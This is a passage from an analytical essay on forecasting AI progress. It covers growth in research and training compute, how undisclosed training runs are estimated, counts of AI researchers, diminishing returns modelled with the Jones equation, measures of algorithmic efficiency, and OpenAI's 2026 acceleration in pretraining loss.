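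A laboratory's total research compute is a better guide to how fast its researchers can work than the compute used in its final training runs, since most of the total goes on trying things out. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, and that only 9.6% of this paid for the final training runs of models it released. The rest went on experiments, generating synthetic data for training, and other research. Final runs took 12.3% of research compute spending at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese developers that disclosed their spending when they went public. Final runs probably account for a larger share of FLOP than of spending, because chips sit idle more often during experiments.

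Because a company divides its research compute between experiments and final training runs, its largest run can grow faster than its total compute for a while. A company that uses a tenth of its research compute on final runs could make the next one several times bigger by running fewer experiments. A forecaster who extrapolated that jump would be assuming that the company could keep moving compute from experiments to final runs, but it has only a limited amount to move.

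The world's installed AI computing power limits how much any developer could obtain and how many copies of a trained system people could run. It's a poor measure of what the leading laboratories have. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20–30% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Measured in H100-equivalents (the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip), OpenAI had about 1.7 million, Anthropic probably a million or more, and xAI 600,000 to 700,000. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million, but chips take time to install, so 12 to 16 million were probably running.

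Google and Meta owned about another third of the world's AI compute, and perhaps half of that went to their frontier AI laboratories. So the five best-equipped developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute. Other uses include choosing which posts and advertisements people see, serving cloud customers, and running smaller developers' models.

Ownership can also mislead, because Anthropic and OpenAI rent most of their compute. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* therefore assigns compute to the developer that uses it.

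| Series | Growth per year | Period | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute of frontier language models | 5x | Since 2020 | 4x to 6x (90% range) |
| OpenAI's total compute | About 4x | End of 2023 to end of 2025 | Tentative, from three year-end figures |
| Anthropic's spending on compute | 4x | 2023 to third quarter of 2026 | No range given |
| OpenAI's spending on compute | 3x | As of November 2026 | No range given |
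| Largest single data centre | 3.3x (doubling every 7 months) | Since August 2024 | No range given |
| World stock of AI compute | About 3x | 2025 | Depends on installation delays |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5x | Since 2024 | Possible further slowing, not statistically significant |

All the figures are from Epoch AI, the more recent ones from *AI scaling*, a page listing its latest findings. Some of the gaps between them are easy to explain. The price of a given amount of computing falls over time, so a company that triples its spending gets more than three times the compute. The world stock can also grow faster than sales for some years, because the stock from earlier years was so small. If sales kept growing at 2.5x, growth in the stock would settle towards the same rate. That 2.5x is much slower than the roughly 6x growth in new capacity that Epoch AI found for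 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. A single trend fitted from 2022 onwards will mix that surge with the slower growth since.

None of these series isolates research compute, and a company's total also includes serving its users. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, according to *Fordulóponthoz érkezett a mesterséges intelligencia?* (2026) in the Hungarian newspaper Világgazdaság. Serving paying users took 27%, and the other 73% covered training, research and free users, among other things. If the share for paying users rises, research compute will grow more slowly than the total. Anthropic has proposed tracking how developers divide their compute. Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) reports an early result, that safety work took 6% of Anthropic's research and development compute in one week of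 July 2026. One week at one company doesn't show a trend, but a regular series of this kind would be very useful to forecasters.

### Spending, hardware and time

The compute used in a training run equals the developer's daily spending on chips, times the FLOP each dollar buys, times the number of days. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that training costs were growing 3.5x a year and chip performance per dollar 1.49x a year. Multiplying these rates gives 5.2x annual growth in training compute, close to the measured 5x.

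Longer runs are already part of the 3.5x, because renting a chip for twice as long costs twice as much. Epoch AI found that the time spent training frontier language models has grown about 1.4x a year since 2020, with a 90% range of 1.3x to 1.5x. Dividing 3.5 by 1.4 leaves 2.5x a year for daily spending, so the full calculation is

2.5 (spending per day) × 1.49 (FLOP per dollar) × 1.4 (days) = 5.2

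The figures don't cover exactly the same period (the chip figure starts in 2023), so their decimals are only approximate. On a logarithmic scale, daily spending accounts for a little over half of the growth, and the rest is split about evenly between better chips and longer runs.

An earlier Epoch AI analysis broke the growth into three physical quantities. The speed of each chip grew 1.41x a year, the number of chips 1.69x, and training time 1.53x. OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4, released in 2023, on about 25,000 chips for 90 to 100 days. After one year of growth at these rates, the equivalent run would use 42,000 chips, each 1.41 times as fast, for about 145 days, which is 3.6 times as much compute. Epoch AI's direct estimate of compute growth over the period it studied was higher, at 4.17x a year, with an 80% range of 3.74x to 4.62x. It attributes the gap to missing data, since it doesn't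 know all three quantities for every model.

After five years at these rates, the run would use 345,000 chips, a large but plausible number. It would also last more than two years, which makes little sense for a developer, because a competitor who started much later with better chips and methods could overtake the developer by the time the run finished.

Epoch AI has worked out roughly where the limit lies. It assumes that algorithms improve 3x a year and that a dollar buys 1.35 times as much computing each year. Waiting a year to start then makes each day of training 4.05 times as productive. If a run has to finish on a fixed date and lasts L years, what it achieves is proportional to

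L × 4.05^(−L)

This is highest when L is 1 / ln(4.05) years, or about 8.6 months. By the same formula, a two-year run achieves less than half as much as an 8.6-month run, while a three-month run achieves two-thirds as much. A developer in a hurry therefore gives up fairly little by stopping early. Faster progress would shorten the best length further, to under six months if algorithms improved 6x a year.

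Epoch AI's 90% range for the limit on training run length is 6.1 to 14.2 months. If the past trend continued, runs would reach the limit around May 2027, with a range from August 2025 to September 2029. In a 2025 conversation, Yafah Edelman, Epoch AI's head of data, said she expected runs to stop getting longer before that. She thought three to six months was reasonable, because developers still have a lot of work to do on a model after the main training and want to release it quickly.

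Once runs stop getting longer, training time adds nothing to growth, even if every run lasts nine months. Removing it leaves about 3.7x a year in the first calculation and 2.4x in the second. Edelman's figure was 2.5x to 3x. At 3.7x, four orders of magnitude of growth take seven years instead of 5.7. Developers could keep up the old pace for a while by training on whole data centres instead of parts of them, but that is also a one-time change.

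### Estimating an undisclosed run

Developers mostly keep their training compute secret, so many of the points on these trend lines are themselves estimates. If somebody knows or can guess the hardware, the calculation is

FLOP = number of chips × peak FLOP per second of each chip × utilisation × seconds

Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites leaked data, analysed by the research firm SemiAnalysis, suggesting that GPT-4 was trained on about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips. Each A100 has a peak speed of 3.1 × 10^14 FLOP per second. At a utilisation of one third, meaning the chips achieve a third of their peak speed, 95 days of training comes to about 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

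Sometimes only the cost of a training run is known, and its compute has to be estimated from that. Denain and Wu convert between FLOP and dollars by assuming that a chip costs between $1.50 and $3.00 an hour and achieves 15% to 35% of its peak in ordinary training. On these assumptions, a run of 10^26 FLOP on chips with a peak of about 10^15 FLOP per second would cost between $120 million and $560 million. An estimate of compute from a known cost is uncertain by the same factor of nearly five.

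Electricity can serve the same purpose for a whole company. OpenAI disclosed that its data centres had a capacity of 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimated which chips OpenAI was using and converted the last figure into the 1.7 million H100-equivalents above. It also checked this estimate against press reports that OpenAI spent $16 billion on cloud compute in 2025. Spread over the chips OpenAI had during that year, the spending comes to very roughly $2 per chip-hour, which is a normal price.

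The other way to estimate a run starts from the model. Training on text takes about six FLOP for each parameter and each token, so

FLOP = 6 × parameters × tokens

Many recent models use only some of their parameters on any given token, and only those count when estimating training compute. Developers often don't disclose how many parameters a model uses per token or how much text it was trained on. Outsiders may then guess the model's size from what the company charges to run it, and the amount of text from how much would make good use of a model that size.

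Such guesses can change a lot, as Vladimir Nesov's reply to backslashN in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, shows. He had estimated that Anthropic trained its Claude Opus 4 models with about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, based on 650 billion active parameters and 120 training tokens per parameter. After Anthropic released new information, he changed his guesses to 450 billion parameters and 60 tokens per parameter, which cut the estimate to about a quarter, or 7 × 10^25 FLOP. If the number of tokens per parameter stays the same, halving the number of parameters cuts the compute by a factor of four, because the smaller model is also trained on half as much text.

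### Anthropic's disclosure

On 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with under 10^26 FLOP. That figure covers all training, including the stages after a model has learned to predict text. Some of these models advanced the frontier, and many used considerably less compute. He said public estimates had typically been too high.

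The disclosure covers only "most" models, so it doesn't give an upper limit for Anthropic's largest training run. Nesov thinks that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, probably used more than 10^26 FLOPs. The disclosure also may not apply to other companies. IT之家's Chinese news report *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进* quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as believing that the company trains more efficiently than its competitors. If so, outsiders who assumed that Anthropic needed as much compute as its competitors would overestimate Anthropic's compute in particular.

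An error in the latest estimate also changes the estimated growth rate. Suppose compute grows 4x a year, and a forecaster has one estimate for each of n consecutive years, all correct except the last, which is ten times too high. Fitting a straight line to the logarithms of the estimates then gives a growth factor of 4 × 10^(6 / (n(n + 1))) a year.

| Yearly estimates in the fit | Fitted growth when the truth is 4x |
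|---|---|
| 3 | 12.6x |
| 5 | 6.3x |
| 7 | 5.1x |
| 11 | 4.4x |

The error has fairly little effect on a long series but matters more in a short one. Joining the first and last of seven estimates would give growth of 5.9x, but would be worse than fitting a line to all seven.

Overestimating the latest run's compute distorts the forecast through both the growth rate and the starting level. If the latest run really used 10^26 FLOP and compute grows 4x a year, it will reach 10^30 FLOP in 6.6 years. A forecaster who starts from 10^27 and uses the seven-year fit of 5.1x a year will expect it in 4.2 years. The starting level accounts for about 1.7 years of the 2.4-year difference. If every estimate in the series were ten times too high, the growth rate would be right and the forecast would be too early by only those 1.7 years.

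A tenfold error is a pessimistic assumption. Nesov's revision was about fourfold, which would change a seven-year fit from 4x a year to 4.6x. Epoch AI's trend also tracks the largest training runs from any company, so overestimating the compute of a mid-sized Claude model needn't affect it.

The estimate of 5x growth a year warrants caution because it mostly describes the years up to early 2025. Epoch AI acknowledges that it has limited data on secret frontier models after that. In 2026 it still listed Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If the record had kept growing at 5x a year, it would have reached about 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP by July 2026. Growth may have slowed, or someone may have done a run that large without disclosing it, and the public data can't settle which.

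### What the largest run leaves out

The size of the largest training run was a good measure of progress when nearly all training compute went into pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Epoch AI estimates that pretraining's share was 90–99% in the early 2020s, when the European Union was drafting its AI Act. Since then, developers have increasingly relied on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Counts of training compute often omit the compute used for reinforcement learning, synthetic data, and distillation (training one model on the outputs of another).

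Even when all training compute is counted, its growth can fail to reflect how much models improve. If reinforcement learning uses 1% of the compute in a training run and a developer increases that amount tenfold, total training compute rises by only 9%, though the model may get much better.

Kaplan's post, which IT之家 covered in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, compares each model's pretraining loss, its average error in predicting text, with a score for its overall capability. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both had a loss of about 0.904, but o1, which OpenAI had trained to reason, scored 142.5 against GPT-4o's 127. GPT-4.5 had a much lower loss of 0.876 but scored only 137, while o3 scored 149 with a loss of 0.902. A forecaster looking only at pretraining would have ranked GPT-4.5 above o3. Transformer reports Epoch AI's estimate that GPT-5, the next main model, took less pretraining compute than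 GPT-4.5, whereas each earlier generation had taken roughly a hundred times more than the one before.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz draws a similar conclusion from OpenAI's own figures in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. He notes that pretraining loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time came from later stages of training. Pretraining has improved quickly again since GPT-5.3. The relation between pretraining and capability has therefore changed twice in a few years, so a forecaster can't correct for it with one fixed adjustment.

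Reinforcement learning also makes it less clear what counts as a training run. Grok 4 was Grok 3 with more reinforcement learning, and Edelman believes the addition took less compute than Grok 3 itself. On that estimate, Grok 4 set a compute record only if its total includes the compute used for Grok 3. Epoch AI earlier left two versions of the Go-playing program AlphaGo out of its trend because most of their compute went into playing simulated games, and including them would have distorted the trend. Language models now spend a growing part of their training on attempts at tasks, so the reason for excluding AlphaGo applies to them more each year.

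These stages are also harder for outsiders to estimate. The formula of six FLOP per parameter per token covers a single pass of training on text, and outsiders rarely know how many attempts a model made at its tasks or how long they were. Utilisation is also lower, because the chips spend most of the time generating text. The growth may not last. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic indicated in early 2025 that they could keep scaling up reinforcement learning at the current rate for only a year or two.

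Training compute also leaves out the compute that reasoning models use on each answer, so two developers with identical training runs can offer systems of different ability if one uses more compute per answer. The number of chips is a better but imperfect guide. Epoch AI found in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6x in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6x.

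A developer's total compute includes what it uses for pretraining, reinforcement learning, experiments and answering users, and it doesn't change when compute moves between these uses. It is therefore probably a better measure than training compute of what a company can do in a given year. But thresholds like Cotra's are for training one system, so total compute can't simply replace training compute in the arrival formula.

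## Measuring research effort and what it yields

Researchers are harder to count than chips. In 2021, in work for Open Philanthropy, Davidson reviewed sources on the growth of the AI workforce, but none reported the rate directly. They gave the number of researchers at a particular time, or the growth in papers or conference attendance, and suggested rates from 3% to 21% a year. He preferred 11.4%, the average growth in peer-reviewed AI papers over 20 years according to the 2019 edition of the AI Index, Stanford University's annual collection of statistics.

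### Why the counts disagree

Later figures differ about as much. According to the 2025 AI Index, the number of AI publications grew 9% a year, from about 102,000 in 2013 to 242,000 in 2023. Submissions to NeurIPS, one of the field's largest conferences, grew 21% a year, from 6,743 in 2019 to 21,575 in 2025.

Counts of papers and conference attendees don't directly measure the number of AI researchers. If someone who used to write one paper a year now writes three, the paper count rises as much as if two more people had each written one. It also rises when a statistician starts calling the same work "machine learning". Conference attendance depends on the size of the hall, the cost of travel and whether people can watch online, and it includes some recruiters. The number of doctorates awarded is a cleaner measure of trained people, but a doctorate takes about five years, so the number partly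 reflects how attractive the field was when those students enrolled. It also leaves out engineers who learned on the job.

Paper counts have become a worse measure of research effort, particularly at the leading laboratories. The share of new AI PhD graduates in the United States and Canada who went into industry rose from about 41% in 2011 to about 71% in 2022. Companies often keep their best methods secret, so a forecaster who counts papers will miss some of the people most likely to build AGI.

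The laboratories' staffs have grown much faster than the field. OpenAI had about 770 employees in November 2023 and reportedly about 3,000 by the middle of 2025, so its staff more than doubled each year. These totals include sales staff and lawyers, and the laboratories rarely publish how many employees do research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, a 2026 update on how AI is changing the company's work, gives a more direct measure for safety and alignment, where the number of working weeks OpenAI documented rose 77% between January and September 2026. Part of the increase came from new hires and part from researchers who moved from other work.

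When a laboratory hires from a university or a competitor, its own research effort grows but the field's total doesn't, so a forecaster can't apply one company's growth rate to the whole field. The field's rate is probably the better one to use for ideas that researchers publish, and the laboratory's rate for ideas that it keeps secret.

It also isn't obvious who counts as a researcher. AI companies pay lawyers, consultants and other experts to write example answers and grading criteria for training. In *The sample efficiency black hole*, the podcaster Dwarkesh argues that this kind of data has driven most recent progress. Developers of open models stay only about four months behind the leaders, and he thinks this is because they can copy data, but not training tricks, by querying the leaders' models. If he is right, a count of researchers should include the experts. But the short lag is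 only modest evidence for his view, because employees also take tricks with them when they change jobs, and different laboratories often find the same ideas.

### Researchers of unequal quality

Ideally, Davidson would have adjusted the growth rate for the quality of researchers. In a study of research productivity across the American economy, the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues approximated this by dividing research spending by a skilled worker's wage. Someone who earns three times that wage then counts as three researchers. This works well if pay tracks ability. But AI pay has also risen because companies are bidding for the same people, so dividing AI salaries by an ordinary skilled wage would show an increase in research effort even if nobody new had joined.

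Fast growth also lowers average experience. If the workforce grows 11% a year and nobody leaves, half of it joined within the last seven years. At a laboratory that doubles its staff every year, half have been there less than a year. Even newcomers as talented as their colleagues need time to learn, and experienced staff need time to teach them. Some researchers will also work on the same idea without knowing it. Doubling the number of researchers therefore probably less than doubles their output.

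### Cumulative effort

With steady growth, most of the research ever done is recent. If the workforce grows by a fraction g each year and has done so for a long time, the share of all researcher-years that fall in the latest n years is

share = 1 − (1 + g)^(−n)

With 11% growth over ten years, this gives 65%. The table applies the same calculation to a field that began in 1956, the usual date for the start of AI research, and grew steadily until 2020.

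| Yearly growth in researchers | Share of researcher-years worked in the last ten years | Years until the total doubles |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 30% | 21 |
| 11% | 65% | 6.6 |
| 21% | 85% | 3.6 |

The early decades add little to the total unless growth was slow. If the number of researchers grew 11% a year, the years before 2000 account for only 12% of the researcher-years worked by 2020, so a bad estimate of how many people worked on AI in the 1970s has little effect on the total.

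The growth rate also affects how much weight to give past failure. At 11% growth, the seven years after 2020 would bring as much research as all the years before. By 2020, researchers had been trying to build AGI for 64 years without success, which is considerably stronger evidence that another ten years is unlikely to make much difference if growth is 3% than if it is 11%.

### Diminishing returns

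A forecaster still has to relate research effort to progress. The economist Charles Jones proposed a simple equation for this in 1995, and Davidson used it for AI:

dA/dt = δ L A^φ

A is the level of technology, dA/dt is how much it rises per year, L is the number of researchers, and δ is a constant. Yearly progress equals the number of researchers times each one's output, which depends on the current level of technology. The exponent φ (phi) controls that dependence. If φ is above zero, earlier discoveries make researchers more productive. If it is below zero, each researcher achieves less because researchers have already used up the easier ideas.

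People usually care about percentage growth, and dividing both sides by A gives

growth rate of A = δ L A^(φ − 1)

If φ is 1, a fixed number of researchers improves the technology by the same percentage every year, and twice as many researchers improve it by about twice that percentage. If φ is less than 1, the percentage shrinks as the technology advances, and the field has to keep adding researchers to hold the percentage steady. This can happen even when φ is positive, because earlier discoveries may help researchers but not enough to keep the percentage from shrinking.

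Historical evidence suggests that φ is below 1. Bloom and colleagues found that the effective number of researchers in the United States grew 4.3% a year from 1930 to 2014, while the economy's growth rate did not rise. In their best-known example, the number of transistors on a computer chip doubled about every two years for decades, but by the 2010s each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

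The chip figures also give a rough value of φ. For A to grow at a constant rate, the number of researchers has to grow at (1 − φ) times that rate. The number of researchers rose eighteenfold over about 43 years, which is 6.7% a year, while A doubled every two years, which is about 35% a year (both as continuous rates). Dividing the first rate by the second gives 1 − φ of about 0.19, so φ is about 0.8.

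When φ is below 1, the equation can also be solved for the total amount of research:

A is proportional to (cumulative researcher-years)^(1 / (1 − φ))

With φ at 0.8, the exponent is 5, so each doubling of cumulative effort doubles the level of technology, A, five times. A field that has accumulated 10,000 researcher-years needs another 1,500 to double A. After ten doublings of A, it has accumulated 40,000 researcher-years and needs another 6,000 for the next. That doubling takes four times as long as the first if the workforce has not grown, and the same time if it has quadrupled.

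Davidson counted each 1% increase in total researcher-years as one trial because, under the equation, each such increase improves the technology by about the same percentage. He assumed that each percentage improvement in the technology had the same unknown chance of producing AGI. This assumption reflects his uncertainty about how many orders of magnitude of progress remain, and someone with a clear idea of what is missing might assign the chances differently.

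### Researchers and experiment compute

AI researchers need chips to test their ideas, and the Jones equation leaves these out. The simplest extension adds experiment compute, C, as another input:

dA/dt = δ L^α C^β A^φ

The exponents α and β measure how much each input matters. If β is 0.5, for instance, quadrupling experiment compute doubles the rate of progress for a given number of researchers and level of technology. This form assumes that enough of one input can always make up for a shortage of the other. There may be a limit to this, because experiments need both people to design them and chips to run them.

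α and β are difficult to estimate from history because researchers and compute have grown together. Suppose, for illustration, that a laboratory's number of researchers grew 1.5x a year, its experiment compute 4x, and its algorithmic efficiency 3x. The progress might have come entirely from researchers, entirely from compute, or from both, and each explanation fits the record perfectly with a suitable value of φ. The explanations' predictions differ only once the two inputs stop growing together.

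| What drives progress | Yearly gain while both inputs grow | Yearly gain eventually, if compute stops growing but researchers don't |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers only | 3x | 3x |
| Both, with equal exponents | 3x | 1.3x |
| Experiment compute only | 3x | Falls towards 1x, meaning no gain |

To learn how easily researchers and compute can replace each other, a forecaster needs cases in which one changed and the other didn't, such as a laboratory that lost access to chips but kept its staff. Such cases are rare, and more years of the same data wouldn't help. The estimate can also depend on how the forecaster sets up the model. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu made estimates in 2025 with data from four AI companies. In one version of their model, researchers and compute could easily replace each other. In another, which accounted for experiments having to grow along with the largest models, they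 could hardly replace each other at all.

Another option is to ask researchers. OpenAI asked its own what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's compute or, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount. If those losses would hurt equally, the equation above makes β about 1.4 times α, so compute matters somewhat more than people. This is weak evidence because it comes from opinions at one company, and because the teams would still have had their agents, which can do some of a missing colleague's work but can't replace missing compute.

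### Measuring algorithmic progress

To measure A for AI, researchers usually pick a level of performance and estimate how much the training compute needed to reach it falls each year. They can do this directly by training an old and a new design to the same standard. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown did this at OpenAI in 2020 for ImageNet, a test of recognising objects in photographs. Matching the best system of 2012 took 44 times less compute in 2019, an improvement of about 1.7x a year.

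Davidson used this result to estimate what research yields. If total researcher-years grew 11% a year, they doubled about once over the seven years, while efficiency doubled 5.5 times. This is close to the five doublings from the chip data. But both calculations credit researchers with the whole gain, including any part that came from growth in experiment compute.

Anson Ho and colleagues published the standard estimate for language models in 2024. They collected more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023 and fitted a scaling law with extra terms for time, which let them separate the effect of better methods from that of bigger training runs. The compute needed for a given accuracy in predicting text halved about every eight months, with a 95% range of 5 to 14 months. This is usually rounded to an efficiency gain of 3x a year, with a range of 1.8x to 5.3x.

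In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimate that efficiency improves faster, by about 6x a year. They consider this higher than earlier work but broadly consistent with it. Most benchmarks stop being useful within a few years because models reach the top score, so the researchers combined many of them in a statistical model that puts the ability of every AI system and the difficulty of every benchmark on one scale. This let them compare systems that had never taken the same test.

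Over six years, the difference between 3x and 6x annual growth in efficiency compounds to a factor of 64. If efficiency grows sixfold every year from 2020, a training run of 10^26 FLOP in 2026 is equivalent to about 5 × 10^30 FLOP with 2020 methods, which is within a factor of about two of the median for Cotra's short-horizon anchor.

Part of the gap may come from what each estimate includes. Benchmark scores reflect gains from reinforcement learning that barely show up in accuracy at predicting text. Scores can also rise because a model uses more compute on each answer. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Price of Progress* that much of the progress on advanced benchmarks was possible only with models that cost more to run. A forecaster who compares benchmark scores with training compute alone would credit better algorithms with gains that came from this extra spending.

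Better data usually counts as algorithmic progress too, since it lets a developer reach the same performance with less training. If Dwarkesh is right about data, much of the measured progress comes from the billions of dollars a year that companies spend on it. This affects projections because spending on expert-written examples may not grow at the same rate as research staff.

Kaplan thinks algorithmic progress has accounted for most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. If so, forecasters need to measure the growth of research effort at least as much as the growth of training compute, but they have worse data on research effort.

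Estimates of both the effort and the gain exist for one small case, the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible on the same hardware. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, contestants cut the time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes, a 33-fold improvement, in 82 steps. METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and had an AI model estimate the work behind each step. Both methods gave roughly 16 hours of human work per 1% gain in speed, most of it on ideas that failed.

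A 33-fold improvement is about 350 successive gains of 1%. At an average of 16 hours each, the whole contest took around 5,600 hours, or less than three years of full-time work by one person. That seems like very little work, but it excludes any work done elsewhere to develop ideas that contestants adopted. METR also stresses that the 16-hour figure is very uncertain, and because it is an average, it doesn't show whether the later gains took more work than the earlier ones.

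### Gains that depend on scale

A method may save much more compute in a large model than in a small one. In 2025, Hans Gundlach and other researchers at MIT tried to trace the efficiency gains between 2012 and 2023 to particular inventions. Earlier estimates implied a gain of about 22,000-fold over that period. The researchers could account for less than a hundredfold from small experiments and a survey of published results. Most of the remainder came from the switch from older networks, which process text one word after another, to the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. The transformer's advantage grows with the amount of compute, so developers of small models gained far less than 22,000-fold.

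How much this inflates an estimate depends on how one measures progress. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) shows this with invented numbers. In its example, a company trains its best model of 2025 with 10^25 FLOP and its best model of 2026 with 3 × 10^25. Matching the 2026 model with 2025 methods would have taken 10^26 FLOP, so the company reports that its methods became about three times as efficient. If it had instead tested the 2026 methods at 10^25 FLOP, matching the result with 2025 methods might have taken 2.5 × 10^25, a gain of 2.5x. The bias is small because compute only tripled between the models. It would be much larger if the company measured the efficiency gain from an old invention after compute had grown a thousandfold.

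Davidson guesses that companies measure progress every few months. If so, their figures are only slightly too high. Published estimates that cover a decade are more prone to this error.

The larger figure may be right for a forecast in which compute keeps growing, since developers will use their methods at larger scales. But if growth in compute slows, a forecaster who projected 4x a year for compute and 3x for algorithms can't lower only the first number. Some of the 3x came from running existing methods on more compute, and that part would shrink too. Compute for experiments would probably also grow more slowly, which would reduce the supply of new methods.

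### The change in 2026

In November 2026, OpenAI released figures that make even a recent trend hard to extend. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the pretraining loss of its models since GPT-3.5, measured on part of the company's own code that it keeps out of training.

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how a language model's loss is calculated. The model sees the beginning of a text and assigns a probability to each possible next token. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, averaged over all the tokens. A loss of 0.99, roughly that of GPT-3.5, means that the model gave the correct token a typical probability of 37%. GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91, which corresponds to 40%. The model with which OpenAI began to solve major open problems in mathematics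 had a loss of about 0.76, which corresponds to 47%.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the figures for METR. They fitted two connected straight lines to the losses by release date, leaving out an unreleased OpenAI model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast.

A scaling law predicts the opposite when effective compute grows by the same factor every year. The part of the loss that training can remove then shrinks by the same percentage every year, so the loss falls by fewer points each year. A faster fall means that effective compute for pretraining must have started growing faster.

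How much faster depends on the floor, the loss that even a perfect model would have. OpenAI says it doesn't know the floor. As a rough illustration, one can borrow the exponents of the Chinchilla law, under which compute rises as about the 6.5th power when the excess loss shrinks. Effective compute then grows each year by a factor of

exp(6.5 × yearly fall in loss / (loss − floor))

| Assumed floor | Growth at a loss of 0.90, falling 0.022 a year | Growth at a loss of 0.80, falling 0.156 a year |
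|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2x | 3.6x |
| 0.3 | 1.3x | 7.6x |
| 0.5 | 1.4x | 29x |

The exponents come from internet text and may be wrong for code. Still, the table suggests that the slow period needs explaining at least as much as the fast one. Compute growing 4x a year and algorithms improving 3x a year should together have given about 12x a year. Unless the floor is quite high, OpenAI's recent pace is below that, and its pretraining pace from 2022 to 2025 was far below it.

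The slow years have ordinary explanations. Transformer reports an Epoch AI researcher's estimate that OpenAI had about 500,000 chips at the start of 2025. A pretraining run a hundred times larger than GPT-4's would have used about half of them for three months, when the company also needed them for experiments and serving users. Reinforcement learning offered a way to improve its models with less compute.

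The same reasons could explain the sudden change. In *gw's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) notes that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and that its president, Greg Brockman, described the model it finished around March 2026 as two years of research coming together. If OpenAI fixed its problems with pretraining, it could have applied two years of accumulated ideas and then used the chips it had bought in the meantime. Progress in the laboratory might have been fairly steady while released models stalled and then jumped ahead. gw considers this the leading explanation, and it seems the most likely to account for most of the change.

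OpenAI likewise attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investment in research and compute, and less to automation. It adds that AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of its most recent models, so automation's share may be growing.

Some of the pattern might also come from the measurement. OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Zvi mentions a concern that the figures may not correct for this. If the newer tokens are longer, each is harder to predict, and the figures would understate progress in the slow period. The change came much too early to explain the drop in 2026. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artifact, and OpenAI admits that the set of test code is small, but Zvi doubts this explanation. A developer can also lower its loss on code by adding more code to the training data, without improving its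 general methods.

Raschka would like to see the losses plotted against training FLOP, but OpenAI hasn't published such a plot. It would help forecasters far more than another release date, because it would show how much of the fall in loss came from bigger runs and how much from better methods.

Until then, the growth rate depends heavily on which period a forecaster uses. Pachocki expects new capabilities to appear at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. Going from 0.76 to 0.69 would take more than three years at the old pace and about five months at the new one. At the average pace over the roughly four years from GPT-3.5 to the 0.76 model, it would take a little over a year. If the jump came from a backlog of research, the faster pace should fade once OpenAI has used up the backlog, and the average is the better guide. If AI is now speeding up research, even five months might be too long an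 estimate.

The sevenfold change also applies only to pretraining at OpenAI. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that three of four measures of capability sped up around the time reasoning models appeared, when OpenAI's pretraining loss was nearly flat. The fourth measure, which gives models only five attempts at unusual programming tasks, showed no acceleration.

Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* describes a separate METR investigation of Anthropic. The investigation found that the capabilities of Anthropic's models had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. A doubling is enough to make a forecast that assumes a constant rate inaccurate, but the evidence falls well short of supporting a sevenfold increase in overall progress.

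## Projecting growth forward and finding where it slows

The cost of training the largest models has recently grown about 3.5x a year. Benjamin Todd's *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, a guide from the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, puts the cost of GPT-4's final training run at about $40 million. If that cost grew 3.5x a year from 2022, one run would cost $900 billion in 2030 and $11 trillion in 2032, about a tenth of the world's current output. Growth will almost certainly slow before then unless AI has enlarged the economy enormously, so a forecaster has to estimate when and by how much.

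### Money

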